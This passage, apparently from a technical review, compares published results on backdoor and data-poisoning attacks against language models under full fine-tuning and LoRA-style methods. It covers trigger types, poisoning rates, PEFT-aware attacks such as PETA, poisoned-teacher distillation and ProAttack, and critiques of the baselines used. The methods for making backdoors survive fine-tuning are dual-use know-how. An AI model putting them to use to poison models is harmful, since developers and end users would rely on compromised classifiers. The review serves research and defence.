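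### What the attacker knew about the data

The same poisoning procedure gave quite different results when the attacker used the user's own dataset. The next table compares the two cases for SST-2, in percent.

| Model | Trigger | Full fine-tuning, substitute data | Full fine-tuning, user's data | LoRA, substitute data | LoRA, user's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | BadNet | 77.63 | 45.80 | 99.70 | 98.35 |
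| BERT | InSent | 68.24 | 77.34 | 100 | 99.23 |
| BERT | SynAttack | 67.88 | 87.97 | 79.32 | 98.38 |
| RoBERTa | BadNet | 13.75 | 44.73 | 99.74 | 100 |
| RoBERTa | InSent | 9.35 | 27.53 | 87.09 | 100 |
| RoBERTa | SynAttack | 58.45 | 79.24 | 71.10 | 97.91 |
| LLaMA | BadNet | 33.66 | 35.97 | 100 | 100 |
| LLaMA | InSent | 14.19 | 99.67 | 100 | 100 |
| LLaMA | SynAttack | 47.19 | 92.30 | 70.85 | 98.57 |

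When the attacker has the user's data, SynAttack no longer stands out for its low ASR under LoRA. Its lower ASR in the other setting therefore has a lot to do with the change of dataset, not only with how common the structure is in clean text. LLaMA's ASR for the inserted sentence under full fine-tuning rose from 14.19% to 99.67%, which removes nearly all of the advantage of full fine-tuning in that case. Zhao and colleagues conclude that training is less likely to overwrite a backdoor when the data doesn't shift. BERT's rare-word backdoor is an exception, since full fine-tuning weakened it more when the attacker had the user's data.

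The near-100% claim depends partly on this assumption. Across SST-2, CR and CoLA, 91 of 99 PEFT results have an ASR of at least 95% with the user's data, compared with 61 of 99 with substitute data, which the researchers consider the more realistic case. Full fine-tuning reached 95% in 12 of 27 results with the user's data and 7 of 27 with substitute data. Many of these results share a base model and a poisoned starting point, so they aren't independent.

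### Customer reviews, grammar and news topics

On CR, with substitute data, LLaMA's rare-word backdoor had an ASR of 99.58% after full fine-tuning and 100% after LoRA, a difference of two reviews out of 481. After full fine-tuning, the ASR was still 90.23% for the inserted sentence and 90.85% for SynAttack, so a LLaMA user would have gained little from full fine-tuning.

The results for BERT on the same reviews were different. Full fine-tuning left attack success rates of 43.17% for the rare word and 27.72% for the inserted sentence, while LoRA left 92.58% and 84.20%. P-tuning v2 lowered the rate for the inserted sentence to 31.18%, about 3.5 points above full fine-tuning. The rate was 93.90% for RoBERTa with the same method, trigger and data, so a rate measured for P-tuning v2 on one base model does not reliably predict the rate on another.

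The CoLA results provide almost no evidence that PEFT is worse than full fine-tuning at removing backdoors that use the two inserted triggers. With substitute data, full fine-tuning left attack success rates of at least 98% in all three models, and LoRA left at least 99.81%. Inserting the triggers may also make the target label correct.

For SynAttack on CoLA, LoRA removed more of BERT's backdoor than full fine-tuning did, leaving an ASR of 16.45% compared with 23.99%. Sampling error on about 721 sentences would rarely produce a gap this large, although a different random seed might. ASR was higher after the other PEFT methods, at 36.75% for prompt tuning, 44.66% for P-tuning v1 and 50.16% for P-tuning v2. When the attacker poisoned BERT with CoLA itself, LoRA removed less of the backdoor than full fine-tuning did, leaving an ASR of 98.34% compared with 85.66%. Prompt tuning removed more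 than either, leaving 73.51%.

The researchers also tested BERT on AG News, with an attacker who had the user's data. Attack success rates after PEFT were all between 98.91% and 99.83%. After full fine-tuning, they were 45.65% for the rare word, 48.31% for the inserted sentence and 94.57% for SynAttack. These are some of the more reliable figures for backdoor survival, because the clean-model baseline is probably low. Shen and colleagues measured a baseline of 6.02% for the structural trigger on AG News.

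### Differences between base models

Zhao and colleagues tested Vicuna and MPT only on SST-2 with the rare-word trigger. Under LoRA, prompt tuning and P-tuning v1, the ASR for both models stayed between 98.46% and 100%. Under full fine-tuning, MPT's ASR was 32.78%, close to LLaMA's 33.66%, but Vicuna's was still 98.57%.

Vicuna is LLaMA with further training on conversations, so architecture can't explain why full fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor from one and almost none from the other. The difference could come from Vicuna's extra training or from chance. The results can't show which, because each of the three percentages is consistent with a single run.

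The number of backdoors in a model may also matter. When BERT contained both the rare-word and the inserted-sentence trigger, full fine-tuning left an ASR of 94.61%, compared with 77.63% and 68.24% when each trigger was planted alone. LoRA kept the ASR at 100%.

For the two inserted triggers, attack success rates varied far less after LoRA than after full fine-tuning. Across all models, datasets and attacker settings, the rate was at least 84.20% after LoRA but ranged from 9.35% to 100% after full fine-tuning. The evidence that LoRA preserves these backdoors is therefore stronger than the evidence that full fine-tuning removes them.

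### A backdoor prepared for PEFT

The backdoors so far were planted without regard to how the user would later train. Hong and Wang studied an attacker who expects PEFT and prepares for it. Their attack, PETA, attaches a temporary PEFT module to the base model during poisoning. If θ stands for the base model's weights and δ for the module's, the attacker looks for

θ that minimises L_attack(θ, δ*(θ)), where δ*(θ) is the δ that minimises L_PEFT(θ, δ)

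L_PEFT is the module's error on clean examples, so the inner problem simulates the user's training. L_attack is the combined model's error on triggered texts, which should get the target label, and clean texts, which should get their correct labels. In practice, the attacker alternates between the two problems. The attacker then releases only the base model, and the user trains a new module on clean data.

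In the main experiments, the attacker knows the task and the PEFT method, and imitates the user's training with the same clean examples the user later trains on. Dirty-label poisoning covers a quarter of all the training data. The base model is RoBERTa-base, about a third the size of RoBERTa-large, and PEFT trains 0.5% of the parameters.

Hong and Wang report a "label flip rate", which, like the standard ASR, is calculated on texts outside the target class. The OffensEval task uses the offensive-language dataset OLID. Prefix tuning, like P-tuning v2, trains vectors at every layer. "Adapters" here means the method that inserts small extra layers.

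| Trigger | PEFT method | SST-2 | OffensEval | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | All three | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sentence structure | LoRA | 95.82 | 99.68 | 99.93 |
| Sentence structure | Prefix tuning | 99.69 | 99.68 | 99.89 |
| Sentence structure | Adapters | 92.97 | 99.68 | 99.95 |
| Biblical style | LoRA | 96.20 | 91.76 | 33.15 |
| Biblical style | Prefix tuning | 97.64 | 97.25 | 99.61 |
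| Biblical style | Adapters | 97.54 | 95.15 | 99.60 |

The results for the fixed-sentence and sentence-structure triggers are strong evidence that a well-prepared backdoor survives PEFT. The results for the style trigger are much weaker evidence, because Shen and colleagues' clean models gave the target label to 80% of biblical-style SST-2 texts and 83% of AG News texts. Hong and Wang don't report a clean-model baseline.

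The lowest rate in the table by far is 33.15%, for LoRA with the biblical style on AG News. When the researchers removed the PEFT module the user had trained from the finished models, kept the final classification layer, and measured again, the rate rose to 99.72%. The backdoor was still intact in the frozen weights, and the LoRA module had been suppressing it. When the attacker made one extra poisoning pass through the data before starting to imitate the user, the rate with LoRA in place was about 99.5%.

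LoRA also slightly suppressed the structural trigger. On SST-2, removing the LoRA module raised the attack success rate from 95.82% to 99.90%. Less clean training left more of the backdoor in place, and the rate under LoRA was 99.69% with 8-shot training, which usually means eight examples per label. Clean PEFT does weaken the backdoor, but in these tests the effect was too small to matter.

With prefix tuning, removing the trained vectors lowered the attack success rate for the structural trigger from 99.69% to 46.13%. This doesn't show that the vectors contained the backdoor, because the classification layer was trained with them and may not process the base model's output properly without them.

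### When the attacker guesses wrong

The abstract of the same work on the ICLR 2024 site, where it is titled *PETA*, describes the attack as effective even without full knowledge of the user's training. The experiments only partly support this. A backdoor prepared for LoRA survived training with adapters, and vice versa, but a backdoor prepared for prefix tuning did not carry over to LoRA or adapters. When the attacker prepared for LoRA or adapters and the user chose prefix tuning, the attack success rate stayed above 93%, but the classifier no longer worked on ordinary text, so a user would presumably reject it.

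Hong and Wang tested what happens when an attacker wrongly guesses the user's dataset by preparing the fixed-sentence backdoor on one dataset and then training on another. The attack success rate was 100% from IMDB to SST-2 and 99.88% from AG News to TweetTopic, a set of tweets sorted by topic, but 20.10% from SST-2 to IMDB. They suggest that the length of IMDB reviews explains the low rate and expect that repeating the trigger would raise it, but they didn't test this.

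### Unfreezing part of the model

If the backdoor survives because the weights containing it are frozen, training some of those weights should weaken it. Hong and Wang tested this on SST-2 by training the original weights of one of RoBERTa-base's 12 layers instead of applying PEFT to that layer. For LoRA, training only the layer's attention weights lowered the attack success rate most. The best layer to unfreeze was usually between the seventh and the tenth, and clean accuracy hardly changed whichever layer they chose.

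They also unfroze the last one to five layers completely. The success rate for the structural trigger fell as they unfroze more layers, but it was still about 56% with five, and accuracy began to fall at four. Unfreezing only the attention weights in layer 7 gave a much lower success rate while training far fewer weights. The choice of which weights to train can therefore matter more than the number trained. This result applies to one small model and one attack, and the user would need triggered texts to find out which layer works best.

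Full fine-tuning can also fail against an attacker who has prepared for it. The researchers tested a 2021 attack by Linyang Li and colleagues that places the backdoor in the early layers, which fine-tuning changes least. After full fine-tuning on clean data, the attack's success rate was 66.85% on SST-2, 100% on OffensEval and 99.91% on AG News.

### Reused baselines and new LoRA variants

*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) copies 36 attack success rates from the 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues, as its appendix states. The rates cover full fine-tuning and LoRA for BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA on SST-2, CR and CoLA, with either a rare word or an inserted sentence as the trigger. For these rates, the two papers therefore provide evidence from only one set of experiments.

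Their paper includes a partial check, in which they trained LLaMA with LoRA on SST-2 and then multiplied the LoRA update by increasing factors. ASR for the rare-word trigger stayed near its maximum at small and moderate factors and fell only at large ones. For this one model and one trigger, the result agrees with the earlier finding that ordinary LoRA leaves the backdoor in place.

The results for three LoRA variants, PiSSA, DoRA and OLoRA, are new. PiSSA starts the two small matrices from the strongest components of the original weight matrix, so the user trains part of what the base model had learned. DoRA separates the size of the weights from their direction and trains both. OLoRA derives its starting matrices from the original weights and gives them orthonormal columns or rows. The table compares the variants' ASRs, in percent, with the copied LoRA figures.

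| Model and trigger | Dataset | LoRA (2024 figures) | PiSSA | DoRA | OLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, BadNet | SST-2 | 99.70 | 42.57 | 56.11 | 35.09 |
| BERT, BadNet | CR | 92.58 | 83.16 | 98.75 | 88.15 |
| BERT, BadNet | CoLA | 100 | 58.11 | 63.80 | 57.14 |
| BERT, InSent | SST-2 | 100 | 99.89 | 100 | 100 |
| RoBERTa, BadNet | SST-2 | 99.74 | 84.82 | 66.23 | 71.84 |
| RoBERTa, InSent | SST-2 | 87.09 | 97.25 | 99.34 | 97.69 |
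| RoBERTa, InSent | CR | 98.82 | 97.30 | 94.39 | 54.89 |
| LLaMA, BadNet | SST-2 | 100 | 98.68 | 99.67 | 91.97 |
| LLaMA, InSent | CoLA | 100 | 94.59 | 99.86 | 84.60 |

Across all models, triggers and datasets, 37 of the 54 attack success rates for the variants are at least 95%. The low rates are mostly for the rare-word trigger in BERT and RoBERTa, while the inserted-sentence trigger usually survived fine-tuning on clean data.

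The comparison doesn't establish that the variants remove rare-word backdoors better than LoRA does, because the LoRA column and the other columns come from different backdoors. Luong and Chen poisoned their own base models, with 1,500 clean-label examples and a starting ASR above 95%. All three variants, though they work in different ways, gave low rates for BERT with the rare word on SST-2 and CoLA. On SST-2 the rates were even below the 77.63% that remained after full fine-tuning in 2024. The simplest explanation may be that this particular backdoor was easier to remove. Running ordinary LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same poisoned BERT would show whether it was.

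The new figures are also the best of several runs, and the researchers don't say how they picked the best one. If they picked the run with the lowest ASR, a typical run would leave more of the backdoor. They trained BERT and RoBERTa for 20 passes through the data and LLaMA for five, which may also affect how much of the backdoor survives.

Accuracy before clean fine-tuning helps show whether a backdoor survived real learning or survived because the model had little left to learn. The BERT model with the rare-word backdoor already classified 86.19% of CR reviews correctly, and the variants ended between 87% and 89%, so it is not very surprising that the backdoor survived. LLaMA started at 51.13% on SST-2, about the level of guessing, and the variants raised its accuracy to about 95% while ASR stayed between 92% and 100%, so its backdoor did survive real learning.

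They also propose RoRA, a modified LoRA, which on CoLA gave a BERT model with 83.32% clean accuracy and an ASR of only 4.85% for the rare word. A classifier can therefore do well on CoLA without calling a sentence unacceptable because it contains "mn", so faulty labels are unlikely to explain the near-100% rates for that trigger. ASR for the inserted sentence was still 60.06%, so faulty labels might explain the rates for that trigger.

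A comparison by Hong and Wang comes closer to an independent test of ordinary backdoors, although it predates the 2024 study. They poisoned RoBERTa-base with a rare word on one dataset, without preparing the model for PEFT, and then applied PEFT with clean data from another. With poisoned IMDB data and clean SST-2 data, the ASR was 89.61%. The corresponding LoRA result from Zhao and colleagues is 99.74%, for a larger RoBERTa and clean-label poisoning. Most of the backdoor survived in both studies, but nearly all of it survived only in the study by Zhao and colleagues. On topic classification, the ASR for the same kind of backdoor was 75.63% from TweetTopic to AG News and only 42.68% in the other direction.

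The base models in these experiments all date from 2018 to 2023 and have at most about 7 billion parameters. Luong and Chen (2026) still used BERT, RoBERTa and the first LLaMA and, like Zhao and colleagues before them, left much larger models to future work. Full fine-tuning gave results 65 points apart for LLaMA and Vicuna, which share an architecture, so its effect on a newer model is hard to predict from these figures.

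## Experiments that fine-tune a clean model on poisoned data

PEFT mostly preserved backdoors that were already in the base model. Experiments that start with a clean model test whether PEFT can also learn a backdoor from poisoned data. If PEFT learns triggers as poorly as it forgets them, the attack success rate (ASR) should be high when the base model is poisoned and low when a clean model is fine-tuned on poisoned data.

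### Full fine-tuning and LoRA on the same poisoned data

Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), several of whom had tested the poisoned base models, found such a difference in *Breaking PEFT Limitations*. This time they fine-tuned OPT, a clean language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on data with clean-label poisoning. For the rare-word trigger "mn" on SST-2, they poisoned 1,000 of the 6,920 training examples (14.5%) and set LoRA's rank to 8. They also tested the inserted-sentence and sentence-structure triggers, as well as ProAttack, a 2023 attack whose trigger is the wording of the prompt that accompanies the text. The table shows ASR in percent.

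| Trigger | SST-2, full fine-tuning | SST-2, LoRA | CR, full fine-tuning | CR, LoRA | AG News, full fine-tuning | AG News, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.23 | 15.51 | 100 | 55.72 | 98.67 | 49.51 |
| InSent | 99.78 | 78.22 | 100 | 47.82 | 96.49 | 75.26 |
| SynAttack | 99.01 | 81.08 | 98.54 | 86.25 | 95.93 | 82.30 |
| ProAttack | 99.89 | 37.84 | 99.79 | 29.94 | 82.07 | 65.93 |

LoRA had the lower ASR in all twelve comparisons, by 12 to 84 percentage points. It still learned the actual task, with a clean accuracy of 95.00% on SST-2 for the rare-word attack, compared with 94.07% for full fine-tuning. An ASR of 15.51% is only about 6.5 points above the baseline of about 9% that Shen and colleagues measured for BERT, so any backdoor effect is small.

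The structural trigger's baseline on AG News was only about 6%, so most of LoRA's 82.30% attack success rate probably does come from a backdoor. LoRA at rank 8 can evidently learn some backdoors from correctly labelled data, though it learned the rare-word trigger much less well.

Zhao and colleagues also tested ProAttack on SST-2 with other PEFT methods. ASR was 39.93% with prompt tuning, 36.85% with prefix tuning and 13.64% with P-tuning, compared with 37.84% with LoRA. Prompt tuning usually trains far fewer parameters than LoRA, so the number of trained parameters can't be the only factor affecting ASR.

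### More poisoned examples, higher rank and changed labels

The 15.51% ASR depends heavily on the number of poisoned examples. With 1,500 instead of 1,000, LoRA's ASR for the rare word rose to 54.57%. Under full fine-tuning, it was close to 100% with more than 250. An attacker therefore needs many more poisoned examples against LoRA, and 1,500 are hard to hide because they make up 22% of the training set and over 40% of the target class.

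Backdoor attacks on full fine-tuning also need a minimum amount of poisoned data. In a test with 50 poisoned examples, a stronger attack raised ProAttack's ASR under full fine-tuning by 73.49 percentage points, so the ordinary attack had reached at most 26.51%.

Raising the rank had an even larger effect. At rank 8, LoRA trained 0.12% of OPT's parameters and ASR was 15.51%. When Zhao and colleagues raised the share of trained parameters to 3.68%, which implies a rank of about 256, ASR rose to 74.92%. The model, dataset and trigger stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that LoRA's capacity matters. But even with about 30 times as many trained parameters, LoRA's ASR remained well below that of full fine-tuning.

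Changing the poisoned examples' labels to the target label also helps the attacker. With these dirty labels, LoRA's ASR was 60.84% on SST-2, 89.19% on CR and 78.26% on AG News, compared with 98.63% to 100% for full fine-tuning. If the other settings matched those of the rare-word experiment, changing the labels raised LoRA's ASR by 29 to 45 percentage points.

The learning rate may explain some of the remaining gap. Zhao and colleagues report a single rate, 0.00002, for all their training. That rate is common for full fine-tuning, but developers often use a much higher one for LoRA because its update to the weights starts at zero. LoRA could still reach good clean accuracy at a rate too low for it to learn the backdoor well, because a pre-trained model has already learned a great deal about positive and negative language and needs only a small adjustment to classify reviews, but it has to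 learn the meaning of "mn" from nothing. The experiment would be more convincing if the researchers had tuned the learning rate separately for each method.

The paper also reports some LoRA results twice, with considerably different values. LLaMA's ASR for the rare word on SST-2 is 64.58% in one comparison and 9.46% in another, though both seem to describe plain LoRA training on the same dataset. A test of the stronger attack's components includes a version with only the ordinary training objective, which should be equivalent to plain LoRA. For OPT, this version gave 28.07% on CR and 73.07% on AG News, compared with 55.72% and 49.51% in the table above. The researchers may have changed a setting between these experiments, or ASR may vary a lot from run to run. Each SST-2 rate in the table corresponds to a whole number of the 909 non-target items, which suggests that it comes from a single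 run. The evidence strongly supports the direction of the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning, but not its exact size.

### Help from a poisoned teacher

Zhao and colleagues then looked for a way to get a high ASR despite PEFT. In their method, the attacker first plants the backdoor in a small model, usually BERT, by full fine-tuning. The attacker then trains the large model with LoRA on the poisoned data while pushing its outputs and internal representations towards those of the small model, which acts as a teacher.

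The next table gives ASR on SST-2 in percent, first for plain LoRA and then with the teacher.

| Trigger | OPT | LLaMA | Vicuna | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 15.51 → 94.94 | 64.58 → 89.99 | 32.01 → 98.79 | 31.57 → 93.84 |
| InSent | 78.22 → 99.56 | 48.84 → 99.56 | 28.27 → 92.96 | 41.47 → 99.45 |
| SynAttack | 81.08 → 92.08 | 83.28 → 93.51 | 79.54 → 87.46 | 77.56 → 92.74 |
| ProAttack | 37.84 → 95.49 | 86.69 → 100 | 61.17 → 99.12 | 75.58 → 100 |

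The teacher raised ASR in every case, and it helped most where plain LoRA had failed. Many of the resulting success rates are close to 100%, as the abstract says, but only 17 of the 32 results for SST-2 and CR are at least 95%, and none of the SynAttack results are. The attack can also lower clean accuracy, which fell from 92.00% to 86.71% for OPT on CR with SynAttack.

These rates near 100% require an attacker who controls the training. In the scenario that Zhao and colleagues describe, a victim who lacks computing power pays the attacker to train the model. Someone who can only add altered reviews to a public dataset can't add a teacher to the user's training program. The attack also needs poisoned training data. When the researchers used a poisoned teacher to train a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on clean data, the rare word's ASR was between 1.87% and 2.42% on the three datasets.

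An attacker who runs the training also has simpler options, such as a higher rank, a higher learning rate or more poisoned examples. But with the teacher, the attack works with a small adapter, so the attacker doesn't have to fully fine-tune the large model.

### LoRA, soft prompts and examples in the prompt

*Last One Standing* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper, found LoRA and soft prompt tuning (another name for prompt tuning) more vulnerable than in-context learning. In in-context learning, the developer trains nothing and puts a few labelled examples into the prompt. The comparison didn't include full fine-tuning, so the finding is compatible with LoRA being much harder to poison than a fully fine-tuned model.

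The main model was GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it using LoRA with a rank of 16, on 200 to 300 examples per task from AG News, TREC and DBPedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories. They used dirty-label poisoning with a Japanese word as the trigger, and added the poisoned examples without removing any clean ones. The poisoning rate ranged from 0.1 to 0.75.

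Under LoRA and soft prompt tuning, ASR increased with the poisoning rate, while clean accuracy fell slightly. Under in-context learning, ASR stayed close to chance, even when three of the four examples in the prompt carried the trigger. The researchers suggest that a model relies more on what it has already learned than on four examples. The methods ranked in the same order in tests on DBPedia with a much smaller GPT2 and with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

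These poisoning rates are very high for a real attack on someone else's data. If the rate is relative to the clean examples, a rate of 0.75 on DBPedia means adding 225 mislabelled entries to 300 correct ones, so 43% of the final training set is poisoned. A developer who checked even a small sample would probably notice the wrong labels.

The comparison between LoRA and soft prompt tuning is also uneven on DBPedia, where soft prompt tuning had 800 training examples and LoRA had 300. At the same poisoning rate, soft prompt tuning therefore received many more poisoned examples. Wen and colleagues chose these amounts so that each method would match the accuracy of in-context learning. On AG News, both methods had 200 examples, which makes that comparison fairer.

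They calculated ASR over the whole test set with the trigger added, including texts that already had the target label. A model without a backdoor would therefore score about 25% on AG News, where the four classes are equally common. They left out SST-2 because poisoning it made the classifiers much less accurate under all three methods, so their results can't be compared directly with the SST-2 results for OPT.

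### Very low poisoning rates

In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. They concluded that LoRA resists backdoors better but is more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the data to make the model less accurate overall. The backdoor finding agrees with the OPT results, though Liang, Hu and colleagues used far lower poisoning rates of 0.1% to 0.45%.

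These rates correspond to 67 to 303 poisoned examples on the larger version of SST-2 and 7 to 31 on the smaller one. The tests also covered CoLA and two tasks on pairs of texts, QNLI and QQP. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and in QQP, it decides whether two questions mean the same thing.

The main plots for the backdoor experiments show accuracy instead of attack success rate. Accuracy on clean text would measure only whether the classifier still worked, while accuracy on triggered text, scored against the true labels, falls as the backdoor gets stronger.

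The scales of the plots suggest that they show accuracy on triggered text rather than clean text. The SST-2 scale goes down to 50%, and poisoning fewer than one example in 200 would hardly lower accuracy on clean reviews that far. A model that gave every triggered review the target label would score about 50% if the test set contained both classes. The CoLA scale goes down to 70%, close to the score for calling every sentence acceptable. The plots can be used to rank LoRA and full fine-tuning, but they don't provide an ASR to compare with 15.51%.

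### ELBA-Bench

The benchmark *ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of experiments, with more than 1,300 covering 12 attacks, 18 datasets and 12 language models. Six of the datasets are for classification, and the others cover tasks such as mathematics, question answering and writing code. Seven of the attacks train the model with LoRA or QLoRA, which is LoRA on a base model compressed to four bits per weight. The other five involve no training and work through the prompt or documents the model retrieves.

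The researchers report that PEFT attacks consistently outperform attacks without fine-tuning on classification. The benchmark leaves out full fine-tuning, so this result doesn't show whether PEFT is easier or harder to poison. The attacker also controls the fine-tuning, though most of the seven attacks differ mainly in their triggers. The poisoned examples have the target label, the poisoning rate for classification is 10%, and training lasts five epochs.

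Liu and colleagues define ASR over all triggered test items, with no exclusion for items that already belong to the target class. The sizes of the test sets also suggest that the researchers included these items. They list 400 items for ASR on SST-2 but 200 for the false trigger rate, the share of inputs with an invalid trigger that get the target label. The numbers are 800 and 600 for AG News, and 1,400 and 1,300 for DBPedia. In each case, removing one class from a balanced set of the larger size leaves the smaller number. If the ASR sets do include the target class, a model without a backdoor would have an ASR of about 50% on SST-2, 25% on AG News and 7% on DBPedia.

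The next two tables show the results in percent for the seven PEFT attacks. On SST-2, where the level without a backdoor is about 50%, they were:

| Attack | Trigger | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | One rare word | 51.50 | 52.00 | 54.50 | 54.50 | 45.00 |
| GBTL | One word chosen by a search program | 100 | 96.25 | 100 | 99.75 | 51.59 |
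| CBA | One word in the instruction and one in the text | 55.25 | 80.00 | 63.25 | 70.00 | 57.75 |
| UBA | A short phrase | 81.50 | 66.50 | 100 | 100 | 72.49 |
| TPLLM | A sentence before the text and one after it | 57.75 | 92.25 | 100 | 56.75 | 48.96 |
| VPI | A phrase in the instruction | 81.50 | 68.25 | 100 | 100 | 94.50 |
| ITBA | A different instruction | 100 | 100 | 99.75 | 100 | 93.47 |

On AG News, where the level without a backdoor is about 25%, they were:

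| Attack | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 27.38 | 100 | 33.62 | 22.25 | 81.82 |
| GBTL | 99.62 | 99.88 | 99.88 | 99.88 | 58.70 |
| CBA | 99.75 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94.36 |
| UBA | 98.38 | 97.38 | 100 | 100 | 83.31 |
| TPLLM | 31.62 | 99.00 | 100 | 85.88 | 93.73 |
| VPI | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.75 | 95.60 |
| ITBA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

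If the test set includes the target class, Llama-2 7B's ASR of 51.50% for BadNets on SST-2 means the attack hardly works. If the model labels between 94% and 100% of the triggered target-class reviews correctly, in line with its clean accuracy, the standard formula would then give an ASR of between 3% and 9%. All five models have ASRs near 50% for this attack on SST-2, so none of them seems to have learned the rare-word trigger.

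On another dataset, of tweets labelled as hateful or normal, BadNets had an ASR of at least 98% for six of the seven models tested, while false trigger rates were below 20%. About 50 of the 500 training tweets carried the trigger, compared with about 40 of the 400 reviews for SST-2. Ten more examples seem unlikely to explain such a large difference in ASR. On some tasks, LoRA can learn a trigger consisting of a single rare word from a few dozen mislabelled examples.

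The choice of trigger matters too. BadNets and GBTL both add one word at the end of the text, but on SST-2 with Llama-2 7B, GBTL had an ASR of 100%, while BadNets barely exceeded the level without a backdoor. However, the researchers used QLoRA, which compresses the base model, for GBTL and, according to their description of the training, ordinary LoRA for BadNets. The compression seems unlikely to explain GBTL's higher ASR, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

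Several of the highest ASRs come from models that classify clean text poorly. On a dataset of spam and legitimate text messages, CBA gave Llama-2 13B an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 50.00%. A model that labeled every message legitimate, the target label, would get the same scores on a balanced test set. On the same dataset, GBTL gave Llama-2 7B an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 54.75%.

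CBA has a further problem. It is supposed to activate only when both of its words are present, but on AG News its false trigger rate was 100% for Mistral and 99.33% for Vicuna, so those models also responded to invalid triggers. Liu and colleagues nevertheless rank CBA second among all the attacks with an overall score of 91.88, behind ITBA with 95.12. Their score averages

1 / (0.3/CA + 0.7/ASR)

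over models and datasets, where CA is clean accuracy. It ignores false triggers, and it takes ASR at face value even where a model without a backdoor would get half of it. BadNets still scores 62.45.

The researchers also average ASR by model over all attacks and datasets, including attacks that involve no training. Mistral has the highest average at 82.24%, followed by Vicuna 7B at 72.80%, Llama-2 7B at 72.60%, Llama-2 13B at 71.32% and Falcon at 66.19%. Falcon's figures need extra caution because several of them, such as 51.59%, can't be fractions of 400 test items. The researchers probably discarded some of its answers, perhaps because they matched no label. One of its rates on the tweets is 7.14%, which would match one success in 14.

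The researchers claim that PEFT attacks transfer well between datasets. For most of the attacks, this means that they poisoned and trained a separate model on each dataset and usually got a high ASR. They didn't plant a backdoor with one dataset and test the same model on another. GBTL comes closer to a test of transfer, because they chose its trigger word using SST-2 and reused it for the other tasks, though they still trained the model on poisoned data for each task. With Llama-2 7B, the word kept an ASR above 99% on all the other classification datasets in the main comparison. The ASR was only 59.86% on DBPedia with Llama-2 13B and 58.70% on AG News with Falcon.

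### ProAttack's rates near 100%

ProAttack's success rate of nearly 100% can lose its original context when cited. Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* reports that the attack reached an ASR close to 100% on several text classification benchmarks while keeping all labels correct. It did so in most configurations of a test with little training data on five datasets and five language models, and in some cases it needed only six poisoned examples.

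The attack uses a prompt as the trigger, without adding an odd word to the text. In the training data, some examples of the target class have one prompt and all other examples have another, so the model learns to associate the first prompt with the target label. Shuai Zhao, the study's first author, told Help Net Security that the risk is realistic because people often reuse prompt templates they find online.

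These high rates come from standard fine-tuning, which updates all the parameters. The same researchers propose LoRA as a defence because training with it substantially reduced ASR. They found similar reductions with prompt tuning and with VERA, another PEFT method. The reduction depends on keeping the rank low, since ASR rises again as the rank increases. On SST-2, ProAttack's ASR against OPT was 99.89% under full fine-tuning and 37.84% under LoRA. But under LoRA it was still 86.69% against LLaMA and 75.58% against Mistral on the same dataset, so LoRA isn't a reliable defence.

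### Which differences explain the conflict

The following table compares results that include an ASR. All are for SST-2 except those from Wen and colleagues and the one in the last row.

| Study and trigger | Labels | Poisoning rate | Tuning method and rank | Model | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, rare word | Clean | 14.5% (1,000) | Full fine-tuning | OPT 1.3B | 99.23 |
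| Zhao and colleagues, rare word | Clean | 14.5% (1,000) | LoRA, 8 | OPT 1.3B | 15.51 |
| Zhao and colleagues, rare word | Clean | 21.7% (1,500) | LoRA, 8 | OPT 1.3B | 54.57 |
| Zhao and colleagues, rare word | Clean | 14.5% (1,000) | LoRA, about 256 | OPT 1.3B | 74.92 |
| Zhao and colleagues, dirty-label test | Dirty | 14.5%, if unchanged | LoRA, 8 if unchanged | OPT 1.3B, if unchanged | 60.84 |
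| Zhao and colleagues, rare word with teacher | Clean | 14.5% (1,000) | LoRA, 8 | OPT 1.3B | 94.94 |
| Wen and colleagues, rare word | Dirty | 10–75%, added to clean data | LoRA, 16 | GPT2-XL 1.5B | Rises with the poisoning rate |
| Liu and colleagues, rare word | Dirty | 10% (about 40) | LoRA, rank not stated | Llama-2 7B | 51.50, or about 3–9 by the standard formula |
| Liu and colleagues, searched word | Dirty | 10% (about 40) | QLoRA, rank not stated | Llama-2 7B | 100 |
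| Help Net Security on ProAttack | Clean | As few as 6 examples | Full fine-tuning | Several | Near 100 |

Much of the apparent conflict over whether PEFT is vulnerable to backdoors comes from different comparisons, and both sides could be right. Wen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues call PEFT vulnerable because it learns backdoors better than methods without training, while Zhao and colleagues and Liang and colleagues call LoRA resistant because it learns them less well than full fine-tuning.

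The OPT experiments directly test how the number of poisoned examples, the rank and the teacher affect ASR, because the researchers varied each one while keeping the trigger and dataset the same. The evidence on labels is nearly as good. Clean-label poisoning, a rank of 8 and an attacker with no control over training all lower ASR, and the 15.51% figure was measured under all three conditions.

Other differences are harder to separate. Liu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0002 and Wen and colleagues used 0.001 for LoRA, 10 and 50 times the rate for OPT. The models also differ in size and training, and the triggers range from a rare word to a whole new instruction. Attack success doesn't seem to rise or fall consistently with model size. With plain LoRA and the rare word on SST-2, Zhao and colleagues measured 15.51% for OPT and 30.36% for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, but they measured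 both 64.58% and 9.46% for a smaller LLaMA.

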